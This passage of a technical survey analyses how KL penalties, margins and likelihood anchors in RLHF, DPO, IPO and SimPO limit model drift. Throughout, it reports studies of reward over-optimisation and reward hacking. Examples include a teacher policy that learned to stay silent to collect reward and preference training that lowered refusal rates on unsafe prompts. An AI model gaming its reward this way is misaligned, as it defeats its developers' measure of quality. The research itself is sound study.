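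For preservation, this is less alarming than the name "catastrophic Goodhart" suggests. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy at almost zero KL keeps any 0-to-1 score almost where it was, though it has gained nothing of value. The more serious problem is that the penalised objective has no maximum under a heavy-tailed reward. Z is infinite for every β, so neither π* nor the bound derived from it exists. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome then depends on how training unfolds, and they consider it more likely that reward and KL both grow without limit than that KL goes to zero.

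To check whether heavy tails occur in practice, the same team used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. The team also searched for sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the space, and other reward models may differ, but nothing in these results points to catastrophic Goodhart in current RLHF. It cannot happen when the reward is bounded, as with the right-or-wrong marks that a program gives to mathematical answers. The recipes that most often drop the KL term use rewards of this kind, so they are also the least exposed to this failure.

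A bounded reward can still be inaccurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit if the reward's error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit. Earlier experiments with learned reward models had nevertheless found over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to the error not being independent of utility, since responses that exploit a reward model also tend to be worse in other ways.

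Huang and colleagues show by example how an accurate-looking reward model and a penalty can fail together. A prompt has four possible responses. The reference policy assigns 50% probability to an ordinary response, 40% to a poor one and 5% to each of two unusual ones. The true rewards are 0.5 for the ordinary response, 1 for one unusual response and 0 for the other two. With only ten preference pairs in the dataset, there is about a one-in-eight chance that neither unusual response appears. Two reward functions then fit the data equally well, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the unusual responses.

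Suppose the reward model learns the swapped version. With β = 0.1, the exact optimum of the penalised objective assigns 94% probability to the worthless unusual response and 6% to the ordinary one, and the average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03. The policy is only 2.6 nats from the reference, well within the reward-gain bound of 6.7, so the theory's guarantee holds despite the large drop in true reward.

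Huang and colleagues respond by adding a χ² divergence to the KL penalty. The χ² term depends on the average of the ratio π/π_ref, while KL depends on the average of its logarithm, so the χ² term grows much faster when a rare response becomes common. The optimal policy can then multiply a response's probability by at most roughly 1 + R/β. When R = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is 11, compared with 22,026 under KL alone. In the four-response example, with the same mistaken reward and β, the optimal policy now gives the worthless response a probability of 26% and the ordinary one 72%, so the average true reward rises slightly, to 0.36.

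Another experiment compared χPO with DPO on summarisation, using a one-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. With β = 0.05, the win rates after one epoch were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO. After four epochs they were 48.0% and 38.0%. With β = 0.005, χPO stayed above 50% throughout, while DPO fell from 14.7% after one epoch to 0.5% after four. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the same β restrains χPO more strongly. At each method's best setting, the difference is within the noise. This evidence suggests that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β or too many epochs better than DPO does.

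The claim that KL is too weak is compatible with other theorists' proofs that KL-penalised RLHF learns efficiently, because those proofs make an extra assumption. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) assumes a bounded reward and a constant that limits how many times more likely any policy within a given KL of the reference can make a response. If that constant is small, the reference data cover everything the policy might do, and the reward model can be accurate there. But a small KL doesn't make the constant small, since a policy within 1 nat of the reference can make a one-in-a-million response 95,000 times as likely.

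Addressing the reward's errors may be more productive than limiting the model's distance from its starting point. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give less weight to a response if a small change in the reward model would reverse whether training encourages or discourages it. Their method had the highest win rate in most settings, as judged by a separate reward model that stood in for true quality.

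### Why DPO's loss need not hold the policy close

The reward-gain bound doesn't carry over to DPO, although DPO's loss is derived from the same optimum. DPO assigns each policy an implied reward, β · log(π/π_ref), and every policy is the exact optimum of the penalised objective for its own implied reward. This holds whether the policy has drifted 100 nats from the reference or hasn't moved at all. The policy stays close only if its implied reward stays within a limited range, and the standard loss doesn't enforce such a limit.

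For a preference pair on which every annotator agrees, the loss is −log σ(β · m), where m is the amount by which training has widened the gap in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected response. The loss keeps falling as m grows, so no value of β sets a point at which the policy must stop moving. The implied preference reaches 99% when m is 46 nats with β = 0.1 and 460 nats with β = 0.01. A larger β does reduce drift in practice, because the gradient fades sooner as m grows.

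A fixed dataset further weakens the guarantee. Online RLHF estimates KL from the policy's own samples, so if probability moves to a strange new kind of text, samples of that text eventually appear and raise the penalty. DPO computes its loss only on the stored responses. In a four-response example from Huang and colleagues, DPO lowers the probability of every response in the dataset, including the preferred ones, and moves that probability to an unusual response that no annotator saw. This matches real DPO runs, in which several teams had seen the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses fall together.

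The example also counts somewhat in DPO's favour, because in it DPO and exact KL-penalised RLHF would produce the same bad policy from the same mistaken reward. An online penalty would keep the divergence within its bound, but the bound is too loose to help. DPO's disadvantage relative to RLHF is therefore real but smaller than it first appears, and the practical difference between DPO and a loss with no reference is even smaller.

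### When the reference is only an imitation

So far, this section has treated the reference policy as worth preserving for its own sake. Often, though, developers trust the people who wrote the example answers, and the reference is an SFT model that imitates those people imperfectly. Cohen and colleagues ask whether keeping a policy close to the SFT model also keeps it close to the people who wrote the answers.

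A small KL divergence from an imitator doesn't, in general, guarantee a small KL divergence from the trusted people it imitates, because KL divergences don't combine as ordinary distances do. Suppose the people never take some action and the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The KL from the people to the imitator is only 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL to the imitator but infinite KL to the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take. Imitation training keeps the KL from the people to the imitator small, but has no comparable effect on the KL from the policy to the people.

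Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program consistent with its data, giving shorter programs more weight. One of these programs copies the demonstrator until some event occurs and then pursues maximum reward. As long as the event has never happened, the data fit this program as well as the one it modifies. If describing the switch takes an extra Δ bits of code, the modified program's weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. A policy that makes the switch therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits over its entire lifetime. This holds however safely the demonstrator behaved. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and this raises the largest safe divergence limit extremely slowly.

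No real model is such an imitator, so the team ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B. The model continued a conversation between a teacher and a student, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning writing the teacher's lines. A small classifier rewarded the policy for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral without the reinforcement learning served as the reference, and the policy's architecture capped total KL at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. The lower cap averages about 0.04 nats per token, which would look tiny on a training curve.

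Under a 20-nat cap on total KL, the policy, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. This led the student to say nothing too, and the student's empty replies earned a steady reward of 0.5 because their sentiment was neutral. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns. After that, the untrained model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. With a 10-nat cap, the policy did the same thing less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the untrained model's teaching better in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat policy and 88.7% with the 20-nat policy. When conversations were longer but total KL was the same, silence was no rarer, and under the 20-nat cap it was more frequent. The paper concludes that practitioners should watch total KL rather than KL per token.

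The experiment covers only one reward and one model, with seven runs, of which the team discarded one because the policy hadn't learned enough. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't test the part of the theorem that links high reward with short programs. The distinction between the starting model and its human sources also doesn't matter to anyone who wants to preserve the model rather than imitate those sources. Even so, the experiment shows that a policy can become a teacher who won't speak while diverging from the starting model by 10 nats, which β = 0.1 and a reward gain of 1 would allow.

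Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. These probabilities sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, a policy within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for a large model.

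They also consider replacing KL with total variation and find it worse. Under a total variation limit, the best policy raises the probability of only the reward-maximising actions, even if the reference is perfect. A finite reverse KL at least keeps an action's probability at zero if it is zero under the reference. For language models this protection is mostly theoretical, since the usual output layer gives every token a nonzero probability.

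### Prompts outside the penalty

These bounds apply to the prompts on which training computes the penalty. The penalty does not directly limit the policy on other prompts. Because the penalty is an average over the training prompts, it can also be small when the divergence on a few of them is large. For example, a mean of 0.1 nats can consist of 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest.

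Luo and colleagues derive a bound for the prompts that matter to forgetting. Let the old policy be the model as it stood after an earlier task, and let D be the average KL per token from the old policy to the new one. The average runs over the earlier task's prompts and over partial responses that the old policy wrote. If H is the maximum response length in tokens and B the range of the earlier task's reward, then

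change in average reward on the earlier task ≤ B · √(H · D/2)

The proof is Pinsker's inequality again, applied to H · D, the total divergence over a whole response. It doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so a developer who kept the old prompts and the old checkpoint could apply the bound to a model trained without any reference by measuring D afterwards.

However, the bound is useful only when D is very small. With responses of up to 1,000 tokens and a reward between 0 and 1, it becomes uninformative once D reaches 0.002 nats per token. To guarantee that accuracy falls by no more than 10 percentage points, D can be at most 0.00002. The mathematics adapter that Davion and Rui trained diverged by 0.09 nats per token, though this was measured on its own task and in the reverse direction. The direction doesn't affect the form of the bound, since total variation is symmetric and Pinsker's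 inequality works both ways, but the choice of prompts matters greatly.

The usual penalty on current prompts gave Luo and colleagues no consistent gain in final accuracy, but it helped in one case, raising GRPO's average over the five tasks from 48.5% to 52.2% on their 4-billion-parameter model. It doubled the score on the navigation task but slightly lowered the score on medical questions. A penalty on the wrong prompts can therefore help, presumably because the model uses the same weights for both sets of prompts. The theorem doesn't cover this empirical tendency.

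To get from outputs to knowledge, Yamamoto and Kawahara must assume that the amount of knowledge stored in a model depends only on its distribution of answers to the relevant questions. They also assume that this amount changes by at most some constant times the total variation between the old and new distributions. Pinsker's inequality then limits the loss of knowledge. The assumption is reasonable if "knowledge" means giving the right answer when asked, but the constant is unknown and the questions still have to be the relevant ones. They describe their results, in which general benchmarks barely changed, as corroboration rather than proof.

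Successive training stages weaken the guarantee further. Each stage commonly uses the previous stage's final model as its reference, and KL bounds from separate stages don't add up to a KL bound on the whole pipeline. Bounds on total variation do add up, so five stages of 0.02 nats each limit the fall in a score to 0.1 per stage and 0.5 overall, provided that every stage covered the same prompts.

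### Four questions for every other restraint

Learning rates, adapters and clipping rules also impose limits. We can fairly judge them against an explicit penalty only if we ask the same questions about each method.

1. What quantity does the method bound? A penalty bounds the divergence between output distributions, at least when training does as well as the reference on the penalised objective. A limit on the weights or on a single update needs a further argument before it says anything about outputs.
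2. On which inputs does the bound hold? A limit on the weights applies whatever the prompt, which is an advantage over KL on the new task, but the resulting change in output may vary enormously from prompt to prompt.
3. For how long a training run does it hold? A penalty measures from a frozen starting point, so its bound doesn't loosen with the number of steps. A limit on each step can add up to any distance over a long enough run.
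4. Does the bound carry over to capabilities or values? For a penalty, Pinsker's inequality provides the link, but only for scores on the covered prompts and only when the divergence is well below 2 nats. Refusals and other values often depend on rare prompts, so whether a penalty protects them in practice is a matter for experiment.

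## Reward margins in preference losses

SimPO's loss has no reference policy, but it has a target margin, γ. With a larger γ, training keeps widening the gap between the chosen and the rejected response for longer and moves the model further from its starting point. In some other preference losses, a margin limits training, because training stops widening the gap once the gap reaches the margin.

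### Three loss shapes

Let d be the gap log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻), d_ref the same gap under the reference policy, and d̄ the gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. The main preference losses come in three shapes:

- Hinge: max(0, δ − d)
- Squared: (d − d_ref − 1/(2τ))²
- Logistic: −log σ(β · d̄ − γ)

In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used the hinge to train models to summarise Reddit posts. They set δ to 1, so the hinge falls to zero for a pair once the chosen summary is about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one.

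The squared loss is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) introduced it to fix a flaw in DPO, which never stops widening the reward margin on pairs where every annotator agrees. Such pairs are common when only a few annotators judge each one. If 80% of people prefer a response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. The problem is less severe in RLHF because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

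Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the fault to what DPO implicitly maximises, the log-odds of being preferred, which go to infinity as a preference approaches certainty. IPO maximises the probability of being preferred, which can't exceed 1, so its loss has a finite target. With τ = 0.1, the target gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses is 5 nats wider than the reference's, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 148.

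SimPO and DPO use the logistic shape. The table compares each loss's push on the gap, defined as the negative of the loss's slope. A positive push widens the gap and a negative one narrows it. Each row gives the distance from the target in that loss's own units.

| Position of the gap | Hinge | Squared | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below the target | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| At the target | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
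| 2 above the target | 0 | −4 | 0.12 |
| 5 above the target | 0 | −10 | 0.007 |

Only the squared loss corrects an overshoot. IPO measures that overshoot from the reference policy's gap, so a policy can reach zero loss and still favour the rejected response, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. For example, if the reference favours the rejected response by 8 nats and the target is 5, a policy with zero loss still favours the rejected response by 3 nats.

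### SimPO's margin as a floor

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives SimPO's gradient and describes it as pushing the preferred and rejected responses apart until the gap between their average log-probabilities per token reaches γ/β. By the same formula, the push is still at half its maximum strength at that point, and it weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

Raising γ therefore strengthens the push at every gap. Suppose β = 2 and the chosen response leads by 0.5 nats per token. The push is 0.27 with γ = 0, 0.50 with γ = 1 and 0.73 with γ = 2. The target can also be very large over a whole response. The best settings for Mistral-7B, β = 2 and γ = 1.6, give a target of 0.8 nats per token. For two 200-token responses, meeting that target would make the chosen one e¹⁶⁰ times as probable as the rejected one, compared with 2.7 times for the hinge in SLiC-HF.

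When Meng and colleagues tried a range of γ values on Mistral-7B, the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly rose with γ, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. The average log-likelihood of the chosen responses dropped as γ rose, and large values eventually degraded the model. These results suggest the opposite of a common view, repeated in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), that γ partly makes up for the missing reference by limiting drift.

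Some margin was still useful. The length-controlled win rate was 16.8% with γ = 0 and 21.5% with the tuned value. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the best γ was 0.3, the difference was much smaller (30.9% against 32.1%). Meng and colleagues suggest that a larger γ fits the preferences better but makes the likelihoods less well calibrated. The sweep measured likelihoods rather than KL, but one would hardly expect the likelihood of the chosen responses to fall if the margin were keeping the model near its starting point.

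β does more than γ to limit movement. The push falls below 5% of its maximum weight once β · d̄ exceeds γ by about 3. With β = 2 and γ = 1, this happens at a gap of about 2 nats per token. With β = 10 and γ = 3, the settings Meng and colleagues later used for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it happens at about 0.6, although γ is three times as large. This fits their measurement of a lower KL divergence at β = 10 than at β = 2. It also means that a value of γ tells us little unless we know β.

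### What a gap leaves free

If β = 2, γ = 1, and the average log-probability is −1.0 for the chosen response and −1.5 for the rejected one, the scaled gap is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals γ, so the loss is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.69. Lowering both averages by 3 leaves the gap and the loss unchanged.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Scaled gap | Loss | Perplexity of chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 2.7 |
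| After | −4.0 | −4.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 55 |

Perplexity is e raised to minus the average log-probability per token, or roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. The chosen response had low perplexity before the shift. Afterwards, a 100-token response is e³⁰⁰ times less probable, but the loss and the strength of the push are unchanged.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that if the starting model has learned to write responses like the chosen ones, the average fall in the chosen responses' log-probability approximates the forward KL. A fall of 3 nats per token would then mean a forward KL of about 300 nats over 100 tokens.

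As with DPO, lowering the total log-probabilities of both responses by the same amount leaves IPO's loss unchanged, even though the loss includes a reference policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) holds that the squared loss keeps the policy regularised towards the reference, because it discourages the ratio between the two responses' probabilities from moving too far. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that controlling this ratio doesn't control either probability. Both are right, because the loss can limit changes in the ratio without limiting changes in the individual probabilities.

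Controlling the gaps in log-probability between responses would keep the model close to the reference if training compared every possible response. Suppose none of these gaps differs from the reference's by more than c nats. Since probabilities sum to one, at least one response has not gained probability. No response's probability can therefore have grown by more than a factor of eᶜ, so the reverse KL is at most c. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a unique optimum likewise assumes that the compared responses cover everything the reference could write. A real dataset usually has two responses per prompt, and the loss does not depend on how much probability the others get.

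Rafailov and colleagues give a small example of this with three responses. If the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A, and the reference treats the two equally, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever A and B are equally probable. They could have 50% each, or 0.5% each with 99% on the third response, which nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through a tree. DPO, IPO and the hinge loss all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, while the probability of the paths in the pair fell.

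### Likelihood displacement

A preference loss can fall while the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses drop, and this often happens in ordinary training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss falls as intended but the chosen responses become less probable than they were before training.

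They reproduced the fall in the preferred answer's probability with one prompt and one-token answers. In each prompt, the model had to agree or disagree with a statement. After a short SFT stage on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single random prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were harmless variants such as "yes". IPO gave similar results.

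This happens because a language model scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's output vector and the model's final activation. To widen the gap between the scores of "No" and "Never", training moves the activation in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors share, including most of what encodes the negative meaning of "No".

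Suppose that along one direction the vector for "Never" has the value −3, "No" −2 and "Yes" +2. The value for "No" is then 1 higher than the value for "Never". If the activation moves by one unit in that direction and nothing else changes, the probabilities change as follows.

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 90% | −2 | 25% |
| Never (rejected) | 5% | −3 | 0.5% |
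| Yes | 5% | +2 | 75% |

Training made "No" 49 times as probable as "Never", up from 18 times. This counts as success under the preference loss, even though the model usually answers "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues' theory implies that displacement is worse when the two responses produce similar activations. To score this similarity, they sum the activations over each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the dot product of the chosen response's sum with itself. They then trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups.

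Pal and colleagues gave an earlier explanation and proposed one of the first fixes. They noticed the problem in pairs that differ by very few tokens, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". Razin and colleagues found that this kind of textual similarity did not predict which pairs in ordinary preference data cause displacement. The two accounts are compatible because nearly identical texts usually produce similar activations, but very different texts can too.

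*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) supports the role of similarity. One training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, with almost no effect on an unrelated response. Responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable. This spillover can work against training when the chosen and rejected responses are similar. Displacement also occurs outside the training pairs. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), both chosen and rejected responses in the test data became much less probable after DPO.

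This can make a model less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. The refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and for Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity, after adjusting for length, prevented the drop, whereas DPO's reference policy did not.

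A model can improve while the likelihood of the chosen responses falls, because the probability may move to better responses. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation runs, win rates at first improved as the chosen responses lost probability, then declined as that probability kept falling. The margin can't distinguish a helpful fall from a harmful one because it doesn't measure where the probability goes.

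### What length normalisation limits

SimPO also divides each log-probability by the response's length, which the *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes as another partial restraint. The evidence for this one is better, but it covers only one kind of drift. Meng and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between a model's average log-probability and response length on held-out responses. It was 0.34 for SimPO, 0.59 for DPO, and 0.82 for SimPO without the division. SimPO's value is close to the SFT model's, so dividing by length kept the correlation near where it started.

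Even with length normalisation, Mistral-7B's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were twice as long after SimPO as after SFT. Without it, they were another 26% longer. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths, removing normalisation made the answers slightly shorter. The effect of normalisation therefore depends on a length bias in the data.

Normalisation may also reduce displacement. In Razin and colleagues' data, the pairs most prone to displacement often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one, because the activations of a long response have a larger sum. If the rejected response has 400 tokens and the chosen one has 100, normalisation gives each rejected token a quarter of the weight of each chosen token. Razin and colleagues extend their theory to SimPO, but their experiments used DPO and IPO, so the size of this benefit is uncertain. Normalisation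 doesn't rule out displacement, because the shift from −1.0 to −4.0 was in normalised units.

### Measured drift under different margins

Rafailov and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the three shapes. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each loss, and measured the KL divergence from the reference policy. All three losses contained the reference policy, and the hinge and squared losses had the same target gap.

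IPO generally ended with a lower KL than the others at the same β and over-optimised less. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimisation. With small values of β, the models did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse as KL kept rising. The hinge performed much like DPO, although it stops widening the reward gap on a pair once the gap reaches a set margin. A plausible reason is that all pairs share the same weights, so training on a pair below the margin can widen the gap on another pair that has already passed it, and the hinge doesn't reverse this.

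SLiC-HF's results also show that satisfying the margin does not guarantee stable outputs. When Zhao and colleagues trained on responses written by other models, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. Training converged when the pairs came from the model's own SFT version instead.

A lower KL on the task doesn't settle what happens to other abilities. Meng and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with these scores:

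| Model | Before | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.1 | 21.8 | 27.1 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.3 | 38.7 | 22.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 50.7 |

IPO preserved mathematics better than SimPO on three models, but on Llama-3-8B it lost more than half of the original score, despite having both a finite target and a reference policy. The team tuned each loss separately, so the comparison between losses doesn't isolate the effect of their shape.

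Newer losses mostly try to set the margin better. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses a reward model to adjust training for each pair, arguing that IPO's uniform target pushes too hard when the two responses are close in quality and too weakly when one is clearly better. DPO already has a margin for each pair, the reference model's log-probability gap between the two responses multiplied by β, which may be why adding γ to DPO didn't help Meng and colleagues. The addition left Mistral-7B's AlpacaEval 2 score almost unchanged and lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's from 26.8% to 23.0%. Yuan and colleagues report that their hybrid method, which keeps DPO's built-in margin from falling below zero, preserves performance on a range of other tasks, which is evidence about forgetting but doesn't measure divergence.

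*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a cap without a reference. It trains the gap towards an optimal margin instead of always widening it, and defines the margin through a ratio of the two rewards, so that β cancels and the margin is bounded. But if β cancels, so does any other number that multiplies both average log-probabilities. A pair at −1.0 and −1.5 is then equivalent to one at −4.0 and −6.0. Adding the same amount to both log-probabilities now changes the margin, but they can still scale together without changing it. The paper supports the method with benchmark scores, which can't show whether this scaling happens in training.

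### How margins answer the four questions

A margin applies to the difference in log-probability between two responses. The squared loss keeps this difference near a finite value, at least at the optimum. The hinge loss stops increasing the difference once it reaches the margin but doesn't pull it back if it goes higher, and SimPO's logistic loss always favors a larger difference. None of these losses bounds the divergence between the trained model's output distribution and that of its starting point.

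The margin is computed only on the stored preference pairs, so it places no constraint on other prompts or on other responses to the same prompts. An online KL penalty covers more, because it applies to whatever the policy writes on the training prompts.

Longer training doesn't change the target of the hinge or the squared loss. Under SimPO the gap keeps growing, but more and more slowly. With plain gradient descent, if the gap grows in proportion to the loss gradient, training for ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 to the scaled gap, or 1.15 nats per token at β = 2. The Adam optimiser, which Meng and colleagues used, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradient, so a shrinking gradient slows training less than this calculation suggests.

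No inequality like Pinsker's guarantees that a model keeps its capabilities or values when the gap between preferred and rejected responses is bounded, because the same gap is compatible with almost any probability for either response. In the refusal experiment, the clearest example, training widened this gap, but the model complied with more of the unsafe requests.

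## Supervised likelihood terms as anchors

SimPO's loss doesn't change when the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall by 3 nats per token. With an added likelihood term, −λ times the average per-token log-probability of the chosen response, the same fall raises the loss by 3λ. This term, an SFT anchor, directly counteracts likelihood displacement. It may also hold the model near its starting point, depending mainly on who wrote the chosen responses.

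### Four losses with a likelihood term

The four reference-free losses that preceded SimPO each combine a preference term with an anchor. As before, d is the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses, and d̄ is the gap per token.

| Loss | Preference term | Text in the likelihood term |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | max(0, δ − d) | SFT examples, or the best of the SFT model's own samples |
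| RRHF | max(0, −d̄), summed over all pairs of ranked responses | The top-ranked response, whoever wrote it |
| CPO | −log σ(β · d) | The chosen response |
| ORPO | −log σ(log of the odds ratio) | The chosen response |

In ORPO, a response's odds are p/(1 − p), where p is e raised to its average log-probability per token.

The four teams had different reasons for adding the term. Zhao and colleagues added it to keep SLiC-HF close to the SFT model without holding a second copy of the model in memory, and noted that an explicit KL term had performed similarly in earlier work. They tried two kinds of anchor text, with similar results. A ranking model placed the trained model's summaries above human-written ones 86.2% of the time when the anchors were SFT examples and 85.5% when they were the model's own best samples. The paper reports no run without an anchor, so we can't tell how much drift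 the anchor prevented.

*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) added a supervised likelihood term so that the model would learn the best available response, which could come from the model itself, ChatGPT or a person. Sampling responses before training doesn't limit where the trained policy ends up, although Yuan, Yuan and colleagues argue that it makes a KL term unnecessary. Their fluency measurements, the perplexity of each model's outputs under GPT-2 Medium, show how much the result can vary. Perplexity rose only from 14.3 to 14.8 when training started from Alpaca-7B, which had already learned to follow instructions, but from 20.8 to 67.1 when it started from LLaMA-7B, which had not.

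*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced CPO for machine translation, derives the anchor from a constraint on KL divergence, as *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) had done. The constraint keeps KL(preferred data ‖ trained model) small, and the starting model doesn't appear in it. The paper calls the distribution of preferred translations "the ideal policy we aim to reach". The starting model generated between 31% and 46% of these translations, depending on the language pair, and the rest came from GPT-4 and human translators.

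ORPO's likelihood term is meant to move the model. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) apply their loss to a pretrained model that has had no SFT stage, and rely on the likelihood term to adapt it to the new domain. When they fine-tuned a small model on chosen responses alone, the rejected responses also became more probable, and the preference term is there to correct this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* nevertheless describes ORPO's likelihood term as playing the same role as a KL penalty towards a reference, which is true only for a particular kind of text.

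### The likelihood and forward-KL identity

Let π₀ be the starting model and π the trained one. If the anchor text consists of samples from π₀, the expected anchor loss is

E[−log π(y)] = E[−log π₀(y)] + E[log(π₀(y)/π(y))] = H(π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The first term, H(π₀), is the starting model's entropy, which training can't change. Raising the likelihood of the starting model's own samples is therefore the same, on average, as lowering the forward KL, and it can be done with a file of saved samples instead of the frozen model.

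If other people wrote the text, with a distribution q, the same algebra gives H(q) + KL(q ‖ π), which is smallest when the model imitates them exactly. Suppose again that the starting model gives responses A and B a 50% probability each, and that these people choose A 90% of the time.

| Trained model's probability of A | Anchor loss on the starting model's samples | Anchor loss on the authors' text |
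|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 2.31 | 0.47 |

In the middle column, moving to 90% raises the loss by 0.51 nats, exactly the forward KL. In the right-hand column, the same move lowers the loss, and the authors' text starts to hold the model back only beyond 90%.

If the total loss is no higher after training than before, the anchor loss can't have risen by more than the initial preference loss divided by λ, because logistic and hinge preference losses can't fall below zero. In the earlier SimPO example, the initial preference loss was about 1.04, so with the starting model's own samples as the anchor text and λ = 1, the forward KL is at most 1.04 nats per response. With λ = 10 it is at most 0.10 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality no 0-to-1 score can change by more than about 0.23 on the anchor's prompts. This bound has the same form as the reward-gain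 bound for an explicit penalty, but it holds only if the anchor loss is averaged over everything the starting model might write, whereas a real anchor uses a finite sample. If the loss averages log-probabilities over tokens, the bound is also per token. If other people wrote the anchor text, the same argument limits only how much less probable that text becomes.

Many anchors use the model's own samples but keep only the best ones, so the identity no longer holds. In the two-response example, if a judge prefers A and picks the best of eight samples, the anchor text is A 99.6% of the time. The shift is limited, because picking the best of n samples multiplies a response's probability by at most n. A model that matched the best-of-eight text exactly would have a reverse KL of at most ln 8, or about 2.1 nats per response. Zhao and colleagues drew eight samples, but at a reduced temperature and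 from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which narrows the text further.

The starting model's original training data are a middle case. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* replaces the usual KL penalty with a likelihood term on the data that produced the reference policy, on the grounds that the reference approximately fits those data. The better the fit, the more closely this term approximates a forward KL penalty, whereas the usual penalty is on reverse KL. Where the reference doesn't fit the data, the term pulls the model towards the data rather than the reference.

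### Replay of earlier data

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes replay, which mixes earlier training data into a new stage, as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. Replay is older than reference-free training. PPO-ptx, a version of RLHF, adds a likelihood term on pretraining text to recover performance lost on public benchmarks, although its objective already contains a KL penalty. Developers evidently found that a penalty on the new prompts did not protect everything they wanted to keep.

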